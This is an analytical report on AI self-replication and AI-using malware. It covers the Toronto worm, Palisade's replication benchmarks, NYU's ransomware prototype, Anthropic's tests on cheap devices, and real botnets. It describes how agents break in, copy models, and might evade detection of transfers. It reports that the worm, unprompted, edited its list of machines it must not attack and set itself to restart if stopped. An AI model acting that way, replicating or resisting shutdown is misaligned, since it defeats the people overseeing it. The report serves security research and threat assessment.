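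In the main runs, Guan and colleagues also served all the model's queries from a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the test network, rather than from the victims' own hardware, so that they could run many experiments at once. They separately tested whether the worm could set up the model on the five machines that were meant to have a GPU. The worm started with an administrator's login and had to install the model, start it and launch a copy of itself that used it. It succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts, compared with 94% when it launched a copy without installing the model.

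The paper shows that the worm can spread and that it can set up its model on a hijacked GPU, but not both in the same run. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the worm might have spread more slowly if it had started with a single GPU. In the main runs, every query passed through the first attacking machine on its way to the pool. The worm is designed to switch to another GPU when one disappears, but these runs did not test whether it could survive losing its original source of answers.

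The 15 runs shared a pool of 30 GPUs, an average of two per run, and each run had about 20 copies of the worm by the end. A few hijacked GPUs could therefore support many more weak devices, as long as the devices could reach them. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years, most of them with enough memory for the worm's model. Few of those are likely to share a network with a weak device such as a security camera, but the device could also query one over the internet.

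The model is far too big for a low-power device. Guan and colleagues withhold its name but report that it is an open-weight model from 2025, quantized to fit on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. That much memory can hold a model of about 120B parameters at 4 bits, so the worm's success is not evidence of what a model small enough for a TV box can do.

The test network was also easier to attack than a real one. The researchers planted at least one weakness in every machine and gave the worm a working login on two of them. No machine had antivirus software or any active defence. Every machine could also reach every other, which is a worst case for the defender. But the weaknesses were copies of real and common ones, and the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding.

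Three machines had flaws that became public after the model's training ended. The worm could look up published information about these flaws while it ran, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An attacker therefore wouldn't need to retrain the model to keep up with new flaws, but the worm would need a way to receive information about them.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network, but Guan and colleagues expect this time to shrink as models and hardware improve.

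One accident shows how hard such a worm could be to remove. The researchers mistakenly packed the network's administrator passwords with the worm's code in one run, which they left out of the results. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which took over the network again.

In other runs, the worm edited a list of machines it was not supposed to attack, and twice it set its program to restart if somebody stopped it. Nobody had instructed it to do either. The isolation held because the researchers enforced it from outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change it.

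### Palisade's replication tests

The Toronto worm usually copied only its program. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research tested whether an agent could also copy the model every time. They gave an agent one instruction, which was to break into a particular server, copy a model and the agent software there, and get them running. An attempt counted as a success if the copied model answered queries on the new machine.

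A year earlier, the benchmark *RepliBench* had split replication into 86 tasks and found that five frontier models could do many of the parts but did not yet pose a credible threat. Palisade's test combined the parts. The table excludes attempts in which the model refused.

| Model | Attempts | Gained full control | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
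| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also reached 33%. With 48 attempts, the 27B model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%, so the two may not be equally good. Refusals can also lower an unmodified model's success rate. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time, and counting those attempts as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%.

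The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen3.5-122B instead of themselves, because they run on their developers' servers and the agent has no access to their parameters. Their results show how well a strong model can install another model on a hijacked machine, while only the Qwen results show a model replicating itself.

All three Claude versions nearly always took over the server, and nearly all of the improvement from 6% to 81% came from better copying and installation. The 27B model copied its files in 56% of attempts but got the copy running in only 33%. The servers had a suitable GPU and well-supported software. Installation would probably be harder on TV boxes or cameras, because their processors, operating systems and free memory vary by product.

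Copies could also make further copies. In a demonstration of a single successful chain, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India, breaking into each through a different weakness. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. In a larger set of tests with Qwen3.5-122B, only 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third.

Whether such a model would keep spreading depends on how many suitable machines each copy can reach:

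new copies per copy = suitable machines within reach × chance of success at each

The number of copies grows if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. At a 33% success rate, each copy would need to find more than three suitable machines, and at 6% it would need at least 17. Repeated attempts on the same machine would lower these numbers. A suitable machine must have both a weakness the agent can exploit and enough GPU memory. Air and colleagues think finding such machines would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

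Their test skipped that search by naming the target. The servers also had one simple planted weakness, no defences, and login details stored where the agent could find them. O'Reilly, an outside expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, also pointed to the planted weaknesses. He said that malware had copied itself for decades, but that using a local model to do it was new, and he had not seen anyone do this outside a laboratory. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about a model escaping by itself.

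### Would anyone notice the files moving?

A common objection to this kind of replication is that copying such large models would attract attention. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 GB. The table shows how long files of different sizes would take to transfer, assuming the connection runs at full speed throughout. The slower speed is typical of a modest home upload connection, and the faster one is typical of a good connection between servers.

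| Model | File size | At 20 megabits a second | At 500 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 13 hours | 32 minutes |
| 27B at 4 bits | about 16 GB | 1 hour 47 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Ternary 8B | 2.2 GB | 15 minutes | 35 seconds |
| 1B at 4 bits | 0.8 GB | 5 minutes | 13 seconds |

The objection is strong for the largest file. An office that monitors its network should notice 119 GB leaving a machine that normally sends very little, and the transfer would occupy a home connection for half a day. The objection is much weaker for models small enough to fit on a low-power device, since many households transfer 2 GB every evening. But those models are also much less capable than the ones in Palisade's tests.

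Air and colleagues agree that defenders could detect the transfers, the sudden GPU use and the network scanning, but doubt that this would work well in practice. Their agents transferred the files in several ways, and large model files are normal traffic between machines used for AI work. In some runs the agent downloaded the model from the public site Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine, though no one had suggested this. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant.

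The comparison with 10 days is not entirely fair, because that figure covers intruders who try to stay hidden and move little data. The point about normal traffic applies to AI servers, but a printer or camera has no ordinary reason to download a language model, so the transfer could stand out on a home or office network if anybody is monitoring it.

Running the model on another machine mostly avoids the problem for weak devices. The Toronto worm had to move the model only to machines with a GPU, and a camera received just the program.

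### Ransomware 3.0 and PromptLock

An earlier prototype kept its model on one server throughout. In *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), Raz, Udeshi and colleagues at New York University (NYU) built ransomware, malware that locks, steals or destroys a victim's files to extort money. At each stage, a small program on the victim's machine queried the model about what to do, and the model wrote the code for that machine. The researchers tested it on a personal computer, a company server and an embedded controller, with ten sets of files for each. The model had to find ten sensitive files among several hundred, choose a suitable form of attack, carry it out and write a ransom note.

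The embedded controller was a Raspberry Pi 4 with 4 GB of memory, set up to look like part of an industrial system. The model ran only on a separate server, which had two GPUs with 45 GB of memory each. The researchers used two open-weight OpenAI models, one with 20B parameters (a 14 GB file) and one with 120B (65 GB). Even the smaller file was more than three times the size of the Pi's memory.

The table shows how well the models did in each setting.

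| Setting | Sensitive files found, 20B | Sensitive files found, 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 78% | 83% |
| Company server | 72% | 78% |
| Embedded controller | 38% | 48% |

Both models were much worse at identifying the important files on the controller. Raz and colleagues suggest that the models have less knowledge of the configuration files that keep a machine running than of private documents. The 20B model's attack code still worked on 93% of the files it selected, and the 120B model's code worked on all of the files it selected. An agent may therefore choose its targets poorly on an unfamiliar device even if it can carry out the attack well.

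The smaller model also made mistakes when writing code to encrypt files. The code ran successfully eight times but followed the intended method only once. Most of the errors were easy to work around, but some could make files unrecoverable even after a victim had paid. The 120B model always got the encryption right, though it often refused to read private files.

A complete attack used about 23,000 tokens, including what the model read. A Raspberry Pi 4 would need about 1 hour and 40 minutes to generate that many at 3.9 tokens a second, the speed Lamouille and colleagues measured for a 1B model. Speed therefore wouldn't prevent a low-power device from running this sort of attack locally, but the 20B model doesn't fit on one, and a 1B model would probably write much worse code.

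Running the model elsewhere put little load on the victim's machine. On the company server, the program used less than 30 KB of network traffic a second and caused none of the heavy disk activity typical of ordinary ransomware. The part of the program that ran the model's code compiled to about 10 MB, small enough to store even on the ASUS router described earlier.

The prototype did not spread between machines, and it was already running on the victim's computer when the tests began. The tests are therefore evidence that a model can direct the later stages of an attack on a small device, but not that it can break in.

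In August 2025, the month the paper appeared, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered ransomware that used a language model. Notebookcheck's *ESET uncovers PromptLock ransomware prototype powered by local LLMs* (2025) reported the discovery and warned that criminals could soon use such software. PromptLock was almost certainly the NYU prototype itself. Both ran their models through the free program Ollama and had them write scripts in Lua, an unusual language for ransomware. *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, an analysis by the security company Splunk, also treats PromptLock as a proof of concept. PromptLock is therefore almost certainly not a separate case, and it isn't evidence that criminals were already using such malware.

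The word "local" in the headline is also misleading. It means the attacker ran an open-weight model without using an AI company's service. In the NYU tests, the model ran on a different machine from the one that held the victim's files.

### Using a model the owner already has

Malware would not have to bring a model or connect to one if the victim's computer already had one installed. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, describes a prototype of this kind from the security company Dreadnode. It used a model on the victim's PC to work out how to attack that PC, so it didn't need instructions from the attacker's server. Security specialists call this "living off the land" because the malware uses what is already on the machine.

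Malware that uses a model already on the victim's computer does not need to transfer a large file or send an outside server regular messages that defenders could notice. But the attacker has to accept whatever model the owner has, which may be too weak for the task. Import AI calls the software very much a prototype, and a single demonstration on a PC is not evidence that the method would work on many different machines.

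Dreadnode's prototype is even weaker evidence about routers and cameras, which rarely come with a language model. The image-recognition systems in some cameras can't write code or plan an attack. The method would become more relevant if manufacturers started putting language models in household devices. Import AI hopes that prototypes like Dreadnode's will persuade developers to isolate on-device models from other software before that happens.

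### Agents that spread as text files

An agent that uses a hosted model can copy itself without copying the model. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running AI agents, defines each agent by a few text files containing its character, aims and notes. These take up about 50 KB, and the rest of the software is free to download. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up 1 TB at 16 bits per parameter, which is 20 million times as much. Even with 1 MB of notes, an agent could upload itself in less than a second on a 10-megabit connection.

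The copying is also technically easy, since current models can find a machine, install the software, add the text files and start the program. Unlike a self-contained worm, the agent then needs somebody to pay for its model. It could use its owner's account, earn or steal money, or use somebody else's access key. Guan and colleagues prevented their worm from using any access keys it found on hijacked machines, but warn that a future worm could use them.

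This kind of agent has at least three weak points when it runs on a rented server. The hosting company can shut down the server, the AI company can close the account, and a payment company can cut off the money. But one of them has to notice the agent first, and an agent that sends ordinary-looking queries resembles thousands of legitimate programs. On a hijacked router or camera, the agent wouldn't need a hosting company because the device's owner would unknowingly provide the machine, so the AI company would be the main obstacle.

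The likely harm is more like that of a computer virus than that of a powerful model escaping from its developer. Such agents could run scams, send spam and use up other people's computing time. They could also become harder to control without anyone planning it. Agents can edit their own text files, so copies would start to differ, and the versions best at spreading and avoiding shutdown would become the most common.

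An agent that lost its account with one AI company could switch to another company or run an open-weight model on a hijacked computer. For the second option, it would need access to a GPU, as the Toronto worm did.

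## Anthropic's experiments on cheap devices and the objections to them

Anthropic's researchers tested whether an AI worm could run on household devices without GPUs. On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across devices such as TV boxes. Their evidence comes from separate tests, none of which combined all the parts. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, names most of the models tested.

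| Test | Machines | Who set up the model | Model they set up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a large model | 15 Android TV boxes | the researchers | Gemma 4 26B | 0.39 tokens a second |
| Unfamiliar hardware | 9 types, including a Jetson Nano, a Mac and a machine with a gaming GPU | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | worked on 8 of the 9 |
| Spreading | 8 cloud computers imitating Android devices | GLM-5.2 | an 8B model | reached all 8 in 4 of 5 trials |

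### Fifteen TV boxes

The researchers put the fifteen boxes on one local network and gave each two of Gemma 4 26B's layers, so every token passed through all the boxes in turn. The model is a mixture-of-experts that uses about 4B parameters per token. At 4 bits per parameter, each box's share would take roughly 1 GB, which fits in a 4 GB device's memory.

At 0.39 tokens a second, an agent would need about eight and a half minutes to write a 200-token step and about 36 hours for the earlier example of a 50,000-token task, not counting the time to read its input. Lamouille and colleagues got 2 to 5 tokens a second from models with 1B to 2B parameters on a single Raspberry Pi 4, so the fifteen boxes were 5 to 13 times slower than one comparable board running a small model.

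The boxes gain competence. In Kasnesis and colleagues' home-automation test, Gemma 4 26B got 91% of the cases right and a 2B model got 53%. Some attacks would also be short enough to run at this speed. The NYU ransomware prototype used about 23,000 tokens for a complete attack, including the tokens it read, and the boxes could generate that many in 16 hours. One of the prototype's two models had 20B parameters, so the comparison is plausible.

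Such hardware could probably generate more than 0.39 tokens a second. Lamouille and colleagues' results imply that a Raspberry Pi 4 reads parameters at about 3 GB a second. Running Gemma at 4 bits requires reading about 2 GB per token, so boxes as fast as a Pi 4 would generate around 1.5 tokens a second if the network and the software added no delay.

But people bought the identical boxes, connected them, divided the model and installed the software, so the result is evidence about what the hardware can run, not about what an agent could arrange. The boxes were also in one place, with no owner to switch them off. Unless other machines hold spare copies of its layers, the model stops when any one box drops out. If each box had a 99% chance of staying connected throughout a 36-hour task, all fifteen would do so 86% of the time, and at 95% each, this falls to 46%.

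Zhou and Freeman also mention smart ovens as possible hosts, but some household gadgets have much less memory than a TV box. An oven built around a microcontroller would have at most about 16 MB, less than a sixtieth of the memory each TV box would need for its share of Gemma.

### Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware

A worm that carries a model has to find a target, gain the ability to run programs on it, get the model working there and then start again from the new machine. According to 华尔街见闻, existing security benchmarks cover the first two steps, and automated programs usually fail at the third. An installer written for one kind of machine may fail on another. Zhou and Freeman think AI malware has an advantage here, because a model can work out how to use a device that the malware's author never planned for.

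Qwen3.5-9B could often do this. It read the error messages, wrote its own scripts, installed missing software and got Llama 3.1 8B running on eight of the nine types of hardware.

That figure counts types of hardware, not attempts, and the success rate per attempt can be much lower. Nolan reports that small models succeeded at the setup task 45% of the time in the first generation. When they left notes for later copies of themselves, the rate rose to as much as 84%. At 45%, the chance of four successful setups in a row is 4%, while at 84% it is 50%. The 84% is the best result from the later generations, so it overstates the typical gain. Notes also presumably help most when the next machine resembles the last one. Still, the rate rose without any change to the models, so a test of one model working alone may underestimate what a chain of copies could do.

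This test is less relevant to the cheapest devices because the models are large. At 4 bits, neither Llama nor Qwen would fit on a 4 GB TV box. Saxton points out that the 9B model is nine times the size of the one that fit on the home lighting board. A Mac or a machine with a gaming GPU is not a low-power device.

Qwen also installed Llama 3.1 8B rather than a copy of itself. To replicate, Qwen would have to install Qwen, and that copy would have to be able to do the same. Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and is a much weaker agent, so a worm that installed only Llama would probably stop spreading.

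### Spreading across eight machines

The third test came closest to a working worm. The researchers planted the worm on one machine in an isolated network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. Its task was to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four trials and seven in the fifth. Because there were only five trials, its true rate of complete success could plausibly be anywhere from under 30% to almost 100%.

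Of the open-weight models in the test, only GLM-5.2 completed every step. Smaller models completed individual steps but couldn't combine them. If a model had an 80% chance of success at each of four steps, it would complete all four only 41% of the time, and it would have to repeat all four on every new machine.

GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. It is far too large for a machine resembling a TV box, so it almost certainly ran on a much more powerful computer while it distributed the 8B model. The agents on weak devices in the Toronto experiment also depended on a model elsewhere. Unlike the replicators that worry Zhou and Freeman, this worm had a central point to shut off, because its copies relied on GLM-5.2 to direct them.

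The test also left out most of the difficulty of breaking in. Each machine had a debug port, a connection meant for developers, that accepted commands without a login. Saxton notes that Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the results as an upper bound. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, also describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed.

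This is a large simplification. In the Toronto experiment, more than half of the attempts that identified the right weakness still failed to gain full control of the machine. An AI worm that had to break into each device would probably reach far fewer than all eight.

The smaller models' failure, however, may depend on the setting. In Palisade's tests, which used servers with a suitable GPU, Qwen3.6-27B replicated in a third of its attempts. So a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters can already replicate under favourable conditions, but cheap Android devices don't provide them.

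### What two million devices would add up to

Zhou and Freeman also estimated the computing power of a very large botnet of cheap devices. According to 华尔街见闻, they based the estimate on Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly off-brand TV boxes and cheap routers. Two million devices in groups of fifteen could run about 133,000 copies of the 26B model. The article gives the copies' combined output as 80,000 tokens a second, equal to that of 40 H100 GPUs.

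The first figure is right, but the second doesn't follow from the measured speed:

2,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 133,000 groups

133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens a second

Each group would have to generate 0.6 tokens a second to reach a total of 80,000 tokens a second. The higher figure may be based on each group working on more than one text at a time, as a pipeline can. If 80,000 tokens a second matches the output of 40 GPUs, 52,000 matches the output of 26.

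Either total is small for two million machines. Even by the higher estimate, matching one GPU would take 50,000 boxes, which at $55 each would cost $2.75 million, far more than the GPU. An attacker who wanted computing power would do better to hijack a few servers. The botnet's advantage would be a very large number of separate agents in places that no one company controls. Each agent could write about 34,000 tokens a day, enough for one short attack.

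The estimate also relies on favorable assumptions about the devices. A router with 256 MB of memory can't hold its share of the model, so a botnet that includes such routers would form fewer groups than estimated. Most homes don't have fifteen TV boxes, so the boxes in a group would have to communicate over the internet. They are already so slow that the extra delay would have a limited effect. Adding 50 ms to each of the fifteen transfers would reduce the speed from 0.39 to 0.30 tokens a second.

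Keeping the groups together would be harder. If one box were unplugged, its group would stop until another machine took its place. 华尔街见闻 writes that unplugging any one box would not affect the network, which Zhou and Freeman compare to a slime mould, but this is true only of the botnet as a whole.

A botnet like this would also grow slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, growing from one device to two million would take 21 doublings, or nine weeks, assuming the worm never ran out of vulnerable devices and nobody interfered.

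An estimate of days roughly fits the measured speed. Suppose that setting up one device takes 50,000 tokens, or 36 hours at that speed. The worm would then need an average of 79 hours per successful setup at a 45% success rate, and about 42 hours at 84%. But each copy of the 26B model needs fifteen devices. If each device took the full 36 hours, a group of fifteen would need 22 days to create another group, even if it never failed.

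The real time could be much shorter, since most of the work for one box would carry over to others of the same type. But an ordinary installer would infect such similar boxes much faster, without needing a model. A model is most useful to a worm when the devices vary, which is also when the worm takes longest to spread.

### Kurtzer's objections

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, rejected the study's conclusion the day after it appeared. Nolan reports that Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs were explicitly instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still fell short of the claim in its headline.

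The objection about the headline is correct if it means that nobody has shown a model replicating across cheap devices without a data centre. The model that could spread was too large for the devices, and the TV boxes ran a different model that did not spread. Zhou and Freeman say only that models "may be capable" of this in their title, and they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Readers who saw only the headlines could easily have missed this caveat.

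Kurtzer is also right about the missing login, but it matters more for the study's success rate than for its main question. Zhou and Freeman wanted to know whether a model could install itself on unfamiliar hardware once it had access. Omitting the login was a reasonable way to isolate that question, but it means that four successes in five trials don't measure the chance that a worm would spread through real homes. Badly secured devices are common, since Kimwolf infected two million of them, but this test doesn't show whether an AI agent could get into them.

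The objection that the model was told to spread matters only if the concern is models replicating unprompted. It doesn't apply to malware, because a criminal would give the same instruction.

The researchers' software launched the programs, which weakens the result only if it launched copies after the first. Somebody has to start the first copy of any worm. But if the software also started the later copies, the agents did not complete the last step of replication themselves, and the test would show less than the phrase "end to end" suggests.

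Saxton instead concludes from the study that computing power is no longer the hard part and that what matters now is what a model has permission to do. That is true of the 1B model in the home test, which fitted easily and ran at a comfortable speed, but the models that are good enough at replication still don't fit on one cheap device. Saxton is right, though, that the worm in Anthropic's test relied heavily on the open port, and closing such ports would stop it whatever model it used.

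### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman extrapolated from how quickly small open-weight models had improved. They concluded that models of 30B parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and that small replicators carrying their own parameters "may be possible soon after".

Other estimates of progress make the first part plausible. Epoch AI estimates that models that run on a gaming GPU trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months and that the best open-weight models trail it by about 4 months, so small models should catch up with the best open-weight model 2 to 8 months after its release. GLM-5.2 was already available in October, so a small model matching it by the end of December would fit these estimates if GLM-5.2 was among the best open-weight models when it came out.

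Puri's finding that the model size needed for a given score falls tenfold in a year provides another check. At that rate, the required size falls by about 40% between 12 October and 31 December. For a 30B model to match GLM-5.2 at the end of the year, a model of about 50B would have had to match it when the study appeared, which is demanding but not absurd.

A trend in general ability may be a poor predictor of replication. In Palisade's tests, successive Claude models were about equally good at breaking in but differed widely in how well they got a copy to work. A small model could match GLM-5.2's average score and still lack the persistence to install software on a device where installation is difficult. A small model could also become able to replicate sooner than its average score suggests, since Qwen3.6-27B replicated more often than Qwen3.5-122B, a model more than four times its size.

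The small model most likely to have met the forecast early is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which came out in August. It does well on command-line tasks but poorly on the hardest agent tasks. Two months after its release, Zhou and Freeman still wrote that models of 30B and under "make mistakes when composing [the steps of replication] end to end". With less than four weeks of 2026 left, high benchmark scores alone aren't enough to show whether the forecast has come true, and a small model would need to complete the same eight-machine test.

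Even a small model that passed would only have matched what GLM-5.2 did, which was to install an 8B model on one machine at a time. To run on TV boxes, a 27B model at 4 bits would have to divide itself among several of them, start each part and keep the group working when an owner unplugs one. In Anthropic's test, people divided the model and started the parts, and nobody unplugged a device. Heavier compression could make this somewhat easier, as PrismML's 1-bit 27B model could run on a single board with 8 GB of memory, but that model is much worse than the original at tool calling, which a worm needs at every step.

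## What botnets and AI-using malware have done so far

Criminals have hijacked cheap devices in large numbers for about ten years, and since 2025 researchers have found malware that queries a language model while it runs. The two have hardly overlapped so far. Botnets of cameras, routers and TV boxes do simple work that needs no model, while the malware that uses a model mostly infects Windows PCs and sends its queries to an AI company.

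### Botnets of weak devices

Mirai, which appeared in 2016, showed how much damage weak devices can do together. It infected cameras, video recorders and home routers that still had their factory passwords, and controlled about 600,000 of them at its peak. Its operators used them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a target so much traffic that it can't serve its real users. In October 2016, an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours.

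In 2017, three young Americans pleaded guilty to creating Mirai, but they had already published its code. Poireault (2026) reports in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* that Mirai variants still turn up on devices in newer botnets.

Recent botnets are larger. In March 2026, US, Canadian and German authorities seized the servers and web domains behind four of them, called Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together they had infected more than 3 million devices, including webcams, video recorders and routers (Tsvetkova, 2026, *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*). Kimwolf alone had reportedly infected more than 2 million, mostly TV boxes.

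Kimwolf grew so fast partly because residential proxy services were already using the same boxes. These services rent out home internet connections, so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary household. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), Kimwolf used a weakness in these services to infect millions of boxes "virtually overnight". Dozens of proxy companies then fixed the weakness, which broke the botnet into smaller pieces.

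In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google blamed Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer whose boxes loaded the malware when the owner first switched them on. Google's researchers found the same malware in karaoke machines and remote healthcare devices.

| Botnet | Main devices | Reported size | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai (2016) | cameras, video recorders, routers | about 600,000 | DDoS attacks |
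| Kimwolf | TV boxes | over 2 million | DDoS attacks |
| XCPE | TV boxes | over 1.3 million | renting out connections, advertising fraud |
| GreedyRat | TV boxes | over 450,000 on one account | renting out connections, fraud |
| JDY | routers | 1,500 | looking for vulnerable targets |

These sizes can't be added together, because one device can belong to several botnets. Size is also a poor measure of activity. Hackread's *Global Police Strike Dismantles Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid, and Mossad Botnet Networks* reports about 25,000 attack commands from Kimwolf, 90,000 from JackSkid and 200,000 from Aisuru.

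Takedowns don't always last. *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reports that a new version of Kimwolf had been running since February, a month before the seizure, and kept running after an arrest in May. It stores the addresses of its control servers on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that no single company can delete. Zhou and Freeman worry that an AI worm would have no central point to shut off, and Kimwolf has already come closer to having none without using an AI model.

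### Why this work suits weak hardware

A DDoS attack needs internet connections much more than computing power. Hackread gives the four botnets' peak traffic as 30 terabits a second. Spread over 3 million devices, that is 10 megabits a second each, or 100 if only a tenth of the devices took part. Each device repeats one simple operation, and the operator chooses the target.

Running a proxy takes just as little computing power, because the device only passes on other people's data. Customers pay for the home IP address, and a better processor wouldn't make that address more valuable.

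JDY's routers have the slightly more complex task of looking for machines with newly announced security flaws, often within hours of the announcement (Constantin, 2026, *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers*). But an ordinary program can do this, because checking for a known flaw means sending a fixed request and comparing the reply with a known pattern.

The programs are also tiny. Mirai's was well under 1 MB, while a 1B-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 800 MB. These botnets' success is strong evidence that attackers can get onto millions of weak devices, but it isn't evidence that the devices could do an agent's work.

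Attackers use AI to build and manage such networks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a Chinese group, APT27, that used Google's Gemini model to help write software for managing a relay network, a chain of devices that hides where an attack comes from. The software listed routers among its supported devices. Another group used Gemini to look for flaws in a brand of router. In both cases the model ran in Google's data centres, and the routers needed no AI software.

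### Malware that queries a language model

LAMEHUG is the first known malware to use a language model in a real attack. Ukraine's national cyber response team, CERT-UA, reported it in July 2025. According to Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload*, the malware arrived as an email attachment, infected Windows PCs and sent its queries to a 32B Qwen model through the AI company Hugging Face. At 4 bits, that model would need about 20 GB of memory, so none of the routers, cameras, TV boxes or small boards described earlier could have run it.

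LAMEHUG used a language model to write commands for two simple tasks, collecting information about the infected computer and copying documents into one folder. Splunk calls the malware unusually sophisticated, but an ordinary script could have done both tasks, so LAMEHUG is better evidence that attackers wanted to try a language model than that they needed one.

MalTerminal is probably older. The security company SentinelOne announced the discovery in September 2025 but dated the malware to before November 2023, because it used an OpenAI service that had since been retired. MalTerminal prompted GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control of the PC. SentinelOne found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack.

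Later cases follow the same pattern.

| Malware | Infects | Model | Who ran the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | Windows PCs | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| LAMEHUG | Windows PCs | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | a hosted service, through Hugging Face |
| PROMPTFLUX | Windows PCs | Gemini | Google |
| HONESTCUE | Windows PCs | Gemini | Google |
| PROMPTSPY | Android devices | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Windows PCs | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini | commercial services |

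Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described PROMPTFLUX and LAMEHUG as part of a shift towards malware that can change its behaviour while it runs. PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE use Gemini to generate new code that antivirus software is less likely to recognise.

PROMPTSPY is the closest of these cases to malware on a low-power device, because it runs on Android, as many TV boxes do. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and the model replies with where to tap or swipe. The infected device only has to describe the screen and carry out the reply, so this design would put little load on a TV box. But the model runs on Google's servers, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the malware. PROMPTSPY's operators had prepared for this kind of disruption and could send infected devices a new access key without reinstalling the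 malware.

CLOSEDQUORUM uses up to four models from different companies. The models vote on each step, choosing from a short menu that includes stealing data and making the malware survive a restart. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) calls it the first publicly documented Windows malware to leave such decisions entirely to commercial models. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) notes that it can keep running if one of the services is unavailable. All four companies would have to cut it off to stop it completely.

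The evidence for CLOSEDQUORUM comes from reading its code. The public copy had placeholders instead of access keys, so Fetterman's team at the security group Cisco Talos never saw it complete an attack, and the team has not confirmed that anybody has used it. Choosing from its menu is also a much easier task than the Toronto worm's. A small model could probably do it, but so could a conventional program with a few fixed rules.

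Malware can also use a model for one stage of a crime. *Infostealer uses LLMs to compile dossiers on victims* (Sims, 2026) describes Volta-Autodoxer, which assesses stolen data ranging from passwords to food delivery receipts. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* describes what may be the same program, which ranks victims' assets by value and can switch to another model or skip the step if a model refuses. An AI company that blocked this malware would make it less efficient but wouldn't stop the theft.

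Malware traffic that looks like requests to an AI model doesn't prove that the malware uses one. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects internet traffic, found malware that disguised messages to its control server as requests to an AI service. The messages lacked details that such requests usually contain, like the name of a model. Akamai concluded that the format was meant to hide the traffic, although it couldn't rule out that the attacker's server ran a model.

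### Agents that work for the attacker

In many recent cases, attackers use AI without installing it on the victim's device. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analyses records that Cisco Talos collected from attackers' computers. These attackers used commercial tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which run their models in the cloud. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet*, describes a person who used Google's command-line agent to build a botnet.

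These agents can work quickly and with little supervision. According to IT Pro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google found that attackers had used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. In November 2026, Google's researchers described a system that exploited already patched flaws without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). So some attacks outside the laboratory are now at least partly autonomous, but neither example is evidence about whether such agents can run on low-power devices.

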